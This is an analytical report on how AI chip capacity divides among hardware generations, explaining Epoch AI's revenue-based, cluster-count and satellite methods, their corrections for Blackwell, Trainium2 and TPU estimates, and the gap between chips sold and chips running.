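Comparisons between generations are harder to defend when they mix number formats. Rubin's 4-bit rate is 25 times the H100's 8-bit rate, but Rubin is only 8 to 13 times as fast when both use 8 bits. "Huang's law", a popular claim about how quickly Nvidia's chips improve, mixes formats, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it gives nearly double the rate of progress they estimated.

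### Memory and the case of the H20

Peak rates don't account for memory, which has improved far more slowly. The rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, called memory bandwidth, has grown by about 23% a year among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

The H20, the Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, shows how far the two measures can diverge. Its peak 8-bit rate is 296 trillion operations per second, 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory (96 GB, compared with 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s). In a fleet with equal numbers of both chips, the H20s would provide 13% of the peak capacity and 54% of the memory bandwidth.

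Buyers evidently valued the H20's memory. By Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the H20 took 13% of spending on the H100, H200 and H20 from 2023 to 2025, but provided only 5% of their peak performance. Those figures imply a price of about $12,000 per H20. At that price, a dollar spent on an H20 bought about a third as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100, but roughly two and a half times as much memory bandwidth. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, so the price doesn't show what the chip would have been worth in an open market. Still, H100-equivalents greatly understate the H20's value to a user whose work is limited by memory.

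Separating the H100 from the H200 is also more important when measuring memory, because the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI therefore had to model the H200's growing share of Hopper sales with an S-shaped curve when it estimated the total memory bandwidth of AI chips.

### Capacity for running AI agents

AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, put particular strain on memory during inference (running a trained model). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, Epoch AI's measure of capacity for such work. In the modelled workload, as described in iXBT's Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request comes with 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has already processed and adds about 1,000 new ones. The index estimates how many such requests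 a chip can serve at once.

A model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. But each request's cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read from it repeatedly as the model generates text. Memory size therefore limits how many requests fit on a chip, and memory bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can serve them. SemiAnalysis adds that systems must also move cached data efficiently between chips, or to slower storage when the fast memory is full.

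Links between chips also matter because they let many chips share one copy of a model. Suppose a model takes up 600 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB between them, which leaves 66 GB per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s, with 268 GB of usable memory each, has about 260 GB per chip left over. Each GB300 can hold about four times as much cached data as an H200, even though it has only 1.9 times as much memory.

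In Epoch AI's model, which also takes account of low-precision arithmetic, a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200. Its peak 8-bit rate is only about 2.3 times as high. The effect on generation shares in mid-2026 was large:

| Chips | Share of agentic inference capacity | Share of peak 8-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 | 47% | – |
| B200 and GB200 | 26% | – |
| All Blackwell | 73% | 50% |
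| Google TPU v7 | 14% | – |
| All other chips | 13% | – |

Blackwell chips had about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak 8-bit capacity as the rest of the fleet. Hopper chips, older TPUs, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei together provided only about an eighth of the total.

Newer chips also make up a larger share of capacity by the index than at 8 bits. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by the index but 2.6-fold at 8 bits. If no chips retired, those in place a year earlier still provided 38% of 8-bit capacity but only 22% of agentic inference capacity.

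These shares are accurate only if the index values each chip correctly. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped, but not errors in the index. iXBT reports that when Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. An equal shortfall on every chip would leave the shares unchanged, but the index ignores how mature each chip's software is, and there is no reason to expect software to hold back all chips equally.

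A measured benchmark suggests an error in the other direction. AA-AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting speed targets for each. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4. That is a 41-fold lead, compared with eightfold in the index. The benchmark's requests averaged about 27,000 tokens, much shorter than those in Epoch AI's model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Strict speed targets can also leave an older chip with almost no usable capacity, even though it would still do well on work that doesn't need fast responses.

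The gap between the two measures may narrow with Rubin. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole fleet, so the fleet's growth should slow. Epoch AI also expects the index to rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin, while the 4-bit peak rate rises 3.7-fold and the 8-bit rate probably rises at least as much. In a fleet with equal numbers of GB300s and Rubin chips, Rubin would account for 69% of capacity by the index and 79% by the 4-bit rate. Peak ratings are therefore likely to overstate Rubin's share of agentic capacity, although they understated Blackwell's.

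## Estimates built from chip makers' revenue

A generation's share of capacity depends on how many of its chips companies have sold and on each chip's peak rate. For most chips in *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates the number sold by dividing revenue by price. It estimates that the main designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that shipments of capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The estimates were about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell when compared with the only totals Nvidia has published.

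A 2023 paper estimated the number of chips Nvidia sold by dividing all of its data-centre revenue by $10,000, roughly the price of an A100. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, when that revenue was $15.0 billion, this gives 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 820,000 for the same year. The paper's method overcounts because about a quarter of the revenue came from networking equipment, many buyers paid more than $10,000 for an A100, and the first H100s were already selling for about $30,000. The error grew as prices rose. For the fiscal year to January 2025, the method would give 11.5 million chips, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of about 4 million. It also cannot show how chips divide among generations, because it treats every chip as an A100.

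### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the part of data-centre revenue that Nvidia calls "compute". The rest comes from networking equipment, such as the switches and cables that connect chips.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
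| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| Feb – Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

The 75% is Epoch AI's assumption, because it found no published split for that year. Compute revenue also includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which came to about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 4% of compute revenue to account for this.

Dividing each quarter's revenue among chip types takes more judgement. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, so Epoch AI collects remarks from earnings reports and calls. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, about a third of the data-centre total. China's share of data-centre sales, which was 19% in the relevant period, helps in estimating revenue from the A800 and H800, the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI assumes no revenue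 from some minor products, such as the L40 (a lower-grade data-centre chip from 2023), so any revenue they earned is counted under other chips.

The next step is to divide each chip's revenue by its price, but published prices vary. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. The figures differ partly because some are for a chip and others are for a share of a complete server. By one estimate an eight-chip H100 server cost 38% more than its chips. But most buyers got their servers from companies such as Dell rather than Nvidia, so Epoch AI estimates that the other server parts brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

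Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in 72-chip racks. Estimates for a GB200 rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but part of that pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per chip and calls its final widening of the range "somewhat unprincipled".

Epoch AI then treats each price range as a probability distribution and simulates the calculation many times with randomly drawn prices. The median result becomes the estimate, and the range containing 90% of the results becomes the uncertainty interval. The distribution is log-normal, so a price 20% above the centre is about as likely as one a sixth below it. The central price is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range (the square root of their product).

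The final step multiplies the number of each type of chip by its rating in H100e. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month into calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over time, then totals them by calendar quarter. This misdates some sales when sales are rising or falling quickly, but it doesn't change the running total.

### One quarter worked through

Nvidia (2025) reported $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. Compute accounted for $43.0 billion and networking for $8.2 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Removing 2.5% for software and cloud services leaves $42.0 billion. In VectorShift's record of the earnings call, Hopper brought in about $2 billion and the H20 about $50 million. If the Hopper figure includes the H20, Blackwell brought in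 the other $40.0 billion, two-thirds of it from the B300.

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Central price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.6 billion | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 617,000 | 2.53 | 1,560,000 |
| B200 | $13.3 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 358,000 | 2.53 | 904,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $1.95 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 | 76,000 | 1 | 76,000 |
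| H20 | $0.05 billion | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 4,400 | 0.15 | 700 |

The total is about 2.54 million H100e, of which Blackwell provides 97%. Epoch AI lists about 180,000 B300s and 97,000 B200s for the part of this fiscal quarter that fell in October. Those figures scale up to 630,000 and 338,000 for the full quarter, so the hand calculation is within 6% of the model's estimate for both chips.

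Price is the largest source of uncertainty here. Raising the assumed B300 price from the bottom of its range to the top cuts the count from 701,000 to 544,000, while deducting 4% of revenue for software instead of 1% lowers it by only about 3%. The split between the B200 and the B300 hardly affects total capacity, because the two chips have the same 8-bit rating and similar prices.

### The check against Nvidia's counts

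Huang's figures of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China through October 2025 provide a rare test of the method. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but probably not the Blackwell one, since Huang counted 6 million dies and 2.54 million chips contain only 5.1 million. The Blackwell gap is also wider than the model's stated uncertainty. Even if every quarter's count were at the top of its 90% interval, the total would be 2.97 million chips, slightly below the 3 million needed to contain 6 million dies.

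The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that a programming error, fixed in January 2026, had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions. This returned the count almost to where it had started and made it almost certain to match Nvidia's figure.

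Huang also said the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion, or nearly $30,000 per chip. Huang may have rounded both numbers, and Epoch AI's figure may include revenue from servers and software. Sales of the L40 probably explain little of the gap, as one analyst expected them to reach only $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. Epoch AI may also have credited Hopper with revenue that belonged to the A100 or Blackwell.

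If the model assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, that would explain why its Hopper count is too high and its Blackwell count too low, but it would account for only about half of the Blackwell shortfall. Removing 300,000 Hopper chips would shift about $9 billion in revenue to Blackwell. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, that is some 220,000 chips.

The rest probably comes from prices. The model assigns about $100 billion to Blackwell, and dividing that by 3 million chips gives $33,000 each. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200, but it fits HSBC's estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU for the boards that go into GB200 racks. Epoch AI also prices every Blackwell chip as a rack version, although standalone B200s cost less and the slower B100 less still. If many buyers chose the B100, the model would undercount chips by more than it undercounts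 capacity.

Blackwell's share of Nvidia's capacity in October 2025 rises from 56% to 62% if we use Nvidia's counts instead of the model's and give every Blackwell chip the same rating.

### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of such revenue. That comes to between $8 billion and $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same reasoning gives about $12 billion for 2025.

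TPUs have no market price, so Epoch AI builds one from a bill of materials. It adds up the costs of the processor die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the remaining parts and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPU v7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and a margin of about 60% brings the price to about $12,000. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price at 2 to 2.9 times the production cost. One research firm put the price of the v7 at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending. Two other outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's.

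The mix of TPU versions is less certain still, since neither company reports it. Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts, who say production switches from one version to the next with little overlap. In January 2026 it revised the model to make these switches faster. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% and their cost by 3%, so the error could not have been found from spending data alone. But it raised their estimated computing capacity by 36%, because the revised mix had more of the powerful new versions.

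Splitting Broadcom's revenue among customers is also getting harder. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with $21.7 billion forecast for the fourth. By then Broadcom was shipping OpenAI's first chip as well as Google's new TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Sales of TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic also make the price harder to estimate, because those customers may not pay what Google pays.

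### Amazon's Trainium and the 2026 correction

Amazon doesn't publish Trainium revenue by quarter, so Epoch AI based its first estimate on data centres. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and wrote in a database note that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon disclosed that it had "1.4 million chips landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

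Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two Project Rainier sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million Trainium2s. Amazon runs these data centres for Anthropic. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. A model built on those ranges gives a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

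If the count at the two sites is right, Amazon's figure implies that those sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s. The highest share possible under the assumed ranges is 77%. So the mistake was probably in the guess about chips elsewhere, and better satellite analysis of the two sites would not have caught it.

Amazon's figure is also uncertain, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. The correction removed about 0.74 million H100e, which is 44% of Trainium2's estimated capacity but only 4% of the total for all designers.

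### Huawei, AMD and Cambricon

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' counts of Ascend chips instead of modeling revenue. Most analysts agree on 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, though the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. They disagree more about 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units of the newer 910C, Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 for all Ascend chips. Epoch AI chose about 600,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis's work was the most detailed.

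That choice largely determines the result. After adding about 200,000 910Bs, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 total at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figures, 350,000 of each chip, would give about 390,000 H100e, below that interval. Epoch AI warns against taking its Huawei intervals too literally.

AMD's case resembles Nvidia's, but the data are poorer. AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI has to estimate the accelerators' share. For 2024, it has a good reference point in AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimates the share at 25% to 40%, which puts accelerator revenue between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion, before accounting for uncertainty about price.

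Cambricon's output is simpler to estimate because the company reports its unit sales, which came to 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators. Each has about a quarter of the computing capacity of an H100, so together they add less than 30,000 H100e.

Epoch AI doesn't count chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips by March 2026, but most were probably older models, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

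### Capacity sold so far

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's first published total, in January 2026, was over 15 million H100e. The Nvidia data in that total ended in October 2025. With the rest of the year included, the total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold during that year.

The quarterly table from late January 2026 allows a full breakdown up to September 2025. The figures below replace the table's original Trainium2 estimates with the corrected ones.

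| Chips | Share of capacity sold, July–September 2025 | Share of all capacity sold by end of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 60% | 36% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 3% | 29% |
| Nvidia Ampere | 0% | 2% |
| Google TPU | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 6% | 6% |
| AMD Instinct | 5% | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 3.7 million H100e | 16.0 million H100e |

Hopper chips had almost stopped shipping by then but still made up more than a quarter of everything sold up to that point. The Ampere figure is a little low because the data begin in 2022.

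The corrected table gives 12.2 million H100e for the end of June 2025, and Epoch AI found that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year. Total capacity in mid-2026 was therefore roughly 32 million H100e, about half of it Blackwell.

The firmest capacity figure for the third quarter of 2026 is Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million H100e for Broadcom's TPU shipments, 2.5 times the figure for a year earlier. If total shipments grew at the same pace, they were about 9.3 million H100e, and TPUs still made up about a fifth of them.

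In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly $20 billion of this, or about 19%, came from Rubin. Nearly all of the rest came from Blackwell systems and networking.

Rubin's share of the capacity shipped was probably larger than its share of revenue. At 8 bits, it is roughly 3 to 5 times as fast as a GB300. If we assume, for illustration, that it cost twice as much, it would have provided between 27% and 36% of the capacity that Nvidia shipped that quarter. The share would be lower if Rubin cost more. The database, which Epoch AI updated on 24 November 2026, gives estimates by chip.

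### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The difference between the 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold rates mostly reflects the choice of starting date rather than a sharp slowdown during 2026.

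Both come from the capacity sold in each quarter, and the January data already contained the lower rate. Nvidia's shipments barely grew during 2022, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. Then Nvidia began producing the H100 in volume as ChatGPT set off a surge in demand for computing. Total quarterly sales rose 5.9-fold, from 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they grew about 2.6-fold a year. A single trend line through all these periods averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth before and after it.

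Partial quarters in the data may also have lowered the January estimate. The first and last quarters in the table are incomplete because Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar. Fitting a trend to only the complete quarters gives growth of about 3.9-fold a year. Including the incomplete ones lowers it to 3.4-fold, close to the published figure.

Incomplete coverage had the opposite effect, raising the growth estimate. AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the data only in 2024, which makes total sales jump in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI considered the effect on growth minimal because these companies then made less than 10% of all chips. But in its own table, they account for about 25% of the capacity sold that quarter, or 22% after the Trainium correction. Leaving them out lowers the trend over complete quarters from 3.9-fold to about 3.6-fold. Neither problem affects the 2.5-fold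 figure much, since the period it measures starts when coverage of the five designers is complete.

The total stock has grown slightly faster than shipments. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. This happens after a surge in sales, when past sales are still small compared with current ones. If shipments keep growing at a steady rate, growth in the stock gradually falls to the same rate, and by mid-2026 the stock's growth had slowed to 2.6-fold a year. The lower figure of 2.3-fold a year comes from an earlier Epoch AI study that combined revenue with records of data-centre clusters, and it covers only Nvidia's chips since 2019.

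Epoch AI finds some signs that shipments have slowed further within the period since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. A temporary lull between chip generations could produce the same pattern, since price-performance rises little while buyers wait for a new design. The data behind the 2.5-fold estimate end before Rubin's first revenue, so we can't yet tell from them whether any such slowdown is temporary or lasting.

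## Estimates built from counts of data-centre clusters

Researchers can also estimate generation shares from data-centre clusters. They record which chips sit in known clusters, work out the mix of generations in that sample, and scale it up to the whole fleet. Epoch AI used this method to estimate shares for Nvidia's chips back to 2017, five years before its sales database begins. The cluster and sales methods give similar results for Hopper, but the cluster method finds about twice as many A100s in 2022. Some newer cluster counts badly understate Blackwell.

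### The February 2025 study, step by step

A cluster is a large group of accelerators on one campus. Epoch AI used a dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and automated web searches. It lists 726 systems, with the type and number of chips in each and the date it began operating. These clusters accounted for only about 20% of what customers spent on Nvidia's data-centre chips, so Epoch AI took the mix of chips from the clusters and the total spending from Nvidia's accounts.

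1. For each month, Epoch AI added up the chips of each model that entered operation in known clusters. It removed the chips of any cluster that a newer one had replaced.
2. It multiplied the new chips by their prices, assuming that a model's price falls 30% a year after release.
3. It moved Nvidia's data-centre revenue three months later, to allow for the time between selling a chip and switching it on.
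4. It assumed that 80% of this revenue came from chips, divided it by the spending visible in the clusters, and scaled up every model by the resulting ratio.
5. It multiplied the number of chips by their peak 16-bit rates and added up the quarters.
6. It deducted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years.

Suppose that in one quarter the known clusters added 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each and 10,000 A100s at $10,000 each, for a total of $400 million. If Nvidia earned $2 billion from chips that quarter, its revenue was five times the spending in known clusters. Multiplying each count by five gives an estimate of 50,000 chips of each model.

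The sample of clusters matters most when Nvidia is selling two generations at the same time. If it is selling only one, all the revenue is attributed to that generation, however few of its clusters have been found.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed capacity had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019 and had reached 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 4 million H100e, by the end of 2024. It then varied the assumptions:

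| Assumption changed | Growth factor per year | Total (10^21 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Prices fall by 10% to 40% a year | 2.3–2.4 | 3–5 |
| Delay of one month or six months | 2.3–2.4 | 3–5 |
| Largest cluster in each quarter left out | 2.4 | 4 |
| Data grouped by year instead of quarter | 2.1 | 4 |

Epoch AI also randomly resampled its clusters 500 times, which gave 90% intervals of 2.2 to 2.5 for growth and 3.6 to 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the total. But resampling the same clusters can't detect bias in which clusters become public. The published tests also cover only the total and its growth, so they provide little evidence of how reliable the generation shares are.

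### Generation shares from 2019 to 2024

The study's quarterly series shows two complete changes of generation:

| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Q4 | 96% | – | – |
| 2020 Q4 | 74% | 24% | – |
| 2021 Q2 | 50% | 49% | – |
| 2021 Q4 | 33% | 66% | – |
| 2022 Q4 | 12% | 87% | – |
| 2023 Q4 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 Q1 | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| 2024 Q4 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Most of the remainder in the early rows is Pascal, the generation before Volta.

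The series is too rough to date anything to the quarter. It has Volta chips running at the start of 2017, before Nvidia had shipped them in volume. Ampere's capacity doesn't change between the second and third quarters of 2020, then jumps tenfold in the fourth, while Volta's grows in the third quarter and not in the fourth. The few clusters that Pilz and colleagues found for that summer probably contained V100s, so the scaling assigned the whole quarter's revenue to Volta.

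The unscaled cluster data give a similar result. Pilz and colleagues found that the H100 accounted for more than half of the total performance in their dataset by July 2024. Hopper passed half in the scaled series a few months earlier, in the second quarter. Part of the difference arises because their dataset includes AMD's and Google's chips and the scaled series doesn't.

### Testing the growth formula

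Volta and Ampere each fell to half of Nvidia's capacity a little under four years after launch, later than the steady-growth formula predicts for a generation sold alone for two years. Most of the discrepancy disappears once the formula uses the actual launch dates and allows for installation time:

| Years from launch until the share falls to half | Volta | Ampere |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, sold alone for two years | 2.6 | 2.6 |
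| Formula, sold alone until the next generation ships | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus three months for installation | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Observed | 3.9 | 3.7 |

These figures use the 2.3-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. Volta fits the prediction because Nvidia took nearly three years to replace it. Ampere lasted about half a year longer than predicted, mostly because Hopper started slowly. Counting Hopper's sales from the stricter date of January 2023 raises the prediction to about 3.6 years.

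This test is fairly easy to pass, because once a generation stops selling, its share depends mostly on how much the fleet grows. Ampere's capacity stopped growing in the second quarter of 2023, at 82% of the total. The fleet grew by a factor of 1.72 over the next three quarters, which implies a share of 48%, compared with 47% in the series. Large errors can come only from the formula's assumptions about how long a generation sells and how soon its chips disappear.

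Hopper provides a better test, because it lost its majority after the study ended. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell only nine quarters after Hopper. With 2.5-fold growth, the formula predicts that Hopper's share of the capacity Nvidia had sold would fall to half after 2.9 years, in about July 2025. Epoch AI's sales estimates put that share at about 54% at the end of June and 43% at the end of September. The four-year pattern of Volta and Ampere would have put the change in late 2026.

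### What newer counts add

Epoch AI now also tracks individual data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* estimates that this database covered 44% of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46%, but with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, according to *Data centers*.

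The estimate for a site usually starts with its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units and fans in a satellite image and convert the counts to power. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. It expects an estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

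A data centre's power capacity alone isn't enough to determine which chips it holds. With servers and other equipment included, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. A 100-megawatt building could hold 69,000 H100s, or 48,000 GB200s with the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. The resulting mix of generations comes largely from the sales and ownership estimates, so it isn't an independent check on them.

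Sites where the owner has named the chips are more informative. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, holds 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, which makes it about 72% Hopper by capacity. Most sites lack this detail. SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its database to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

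Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts only chips in named clusters. It lists 460,904 Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in operation on 1 July 2026. For Blackwell, it lists 120,152 in operation, 308,640 more in racks that owners were still installing, and over 1.6 million that they had only announced. The index is useful because it separates these stages, which news reports about large orders often blur.

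The same index counts which chips AI researchers name in their papers. It projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 in 2026, compared with 9,823 of the H100 and H200 and 902 of Blackwell. Yet the A100 probably provides only 1% or 2% of the world's capacity. Mentions are a poor guide to capacity because papers appear long after the experiments and the companies with the newest chips publish little. They suggest, however, that academic researchers work with chips much older than the average one in service.

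Data on owners and users are useful mainly for showing whose chips are missing from cluster counts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Cluster counts cover some of these companies poorly. The dataset behind the February 2025 study included 43% of Meta's H100s but only about 5% of Google's.

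Comparing a company's power use with its computing capacity could in principle reveal its mix of chip generations, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. After small adjustments, that would mean about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.4 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI separately estimated 1.64 million H100e from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing. That suggests a mixture, but the 90% interval, 1.14 million to 2.41 million, includes both the all-Hopper and all-GB200 figures.

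### What the counts miss

Cloud companies gain little by describing any but their largest clusters, and Chinese companies may keep theirs secret to avoid the attention of American regulators. Missing clusters distort the generations' shares because coverage is uneven. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 20% to 37% of H100s and H200s but only 8% to 16% of A100s. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and A100s in a quarter, coverage at the midpoints of those ranges would make H100s appear to be about 70% of the chips. The dataset therefore overstates Hopper's share of sales in 2023, when Nvidia was selling both generations.

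The cluster counts cover only about 2% of chips made for China, such as the H20. The scaling step therefore treats H20 revenue as if it came mostly from H100s. The H20 offered much less peak performance per dollar than the H100, so this also inflates the estimate of Hopper's capacity.

Retired clusters have the opposite effect, because owners usually announce new data centres but not closures. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), an upgrade gets a new entry if it raises a cluster's performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips. If an owner swaps a third of the old chips for a few new ones, the upgrade might meet neither condition, and the removed chips would stay in the count. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* notes that owners were retiring several A100 fleets by October 2026, so this error is probably growing, although Ampere's share is now small.

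Resold chips also make old generations look larger. If a company builds a new cluster from used A100s, the study's method counts the chips as new purchases from Nvidia. It then assigns part of that quarter's revenue to Ampere instead of the generation Nvidia was actually selling.

The satellite database overrepresents new chips because, with some exceptions, it includes only sites that began operating in 2024 or later, and many A100s and early H100s are in older buildings. The database also misses many sites below 100 megawatts. These could add up to a lot of capacity, but it's unclear whether their chips are older or newer than average.

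### Chips sold but not yet running

After a chip maker records a sale, someone still has to build, ship and install the server and connect its power and cooling. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has said installation took about three months, a time it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

When sales are growing quickly, even a short delay before chips start running leaves many of them idle. The fraction running is roughly the stock one delay ago divided by the stock today. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, that fraction is 93% for a delay of one month, 80% for three months and 63% for six. Google's and Meta's fleets grew faster than that in 2025, so Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of Google's capacity (90% interval 55% to 88%) and 74% of Meta's was running at the end of the year. These percentages are calculated from an assumed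 delay, not measured directly.

The missing capacity is nearly all of the newest generation. With a delay of one quarter, the mix running at the end of September 2025 was the mix sold by the end of June:

| Share of all five designers' capacity, end of September 2025 | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 29% | 36% |
| Running, if installation takes one quarter | 37% | 29% |

So Blackwell led in capacity sold, but Hopper probably still led in capacity in use. The true gap between capacity sold and capacity in use may have been wider in early 2025, when overheating in GB200 racks delayed many installations for months after delivery. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300.

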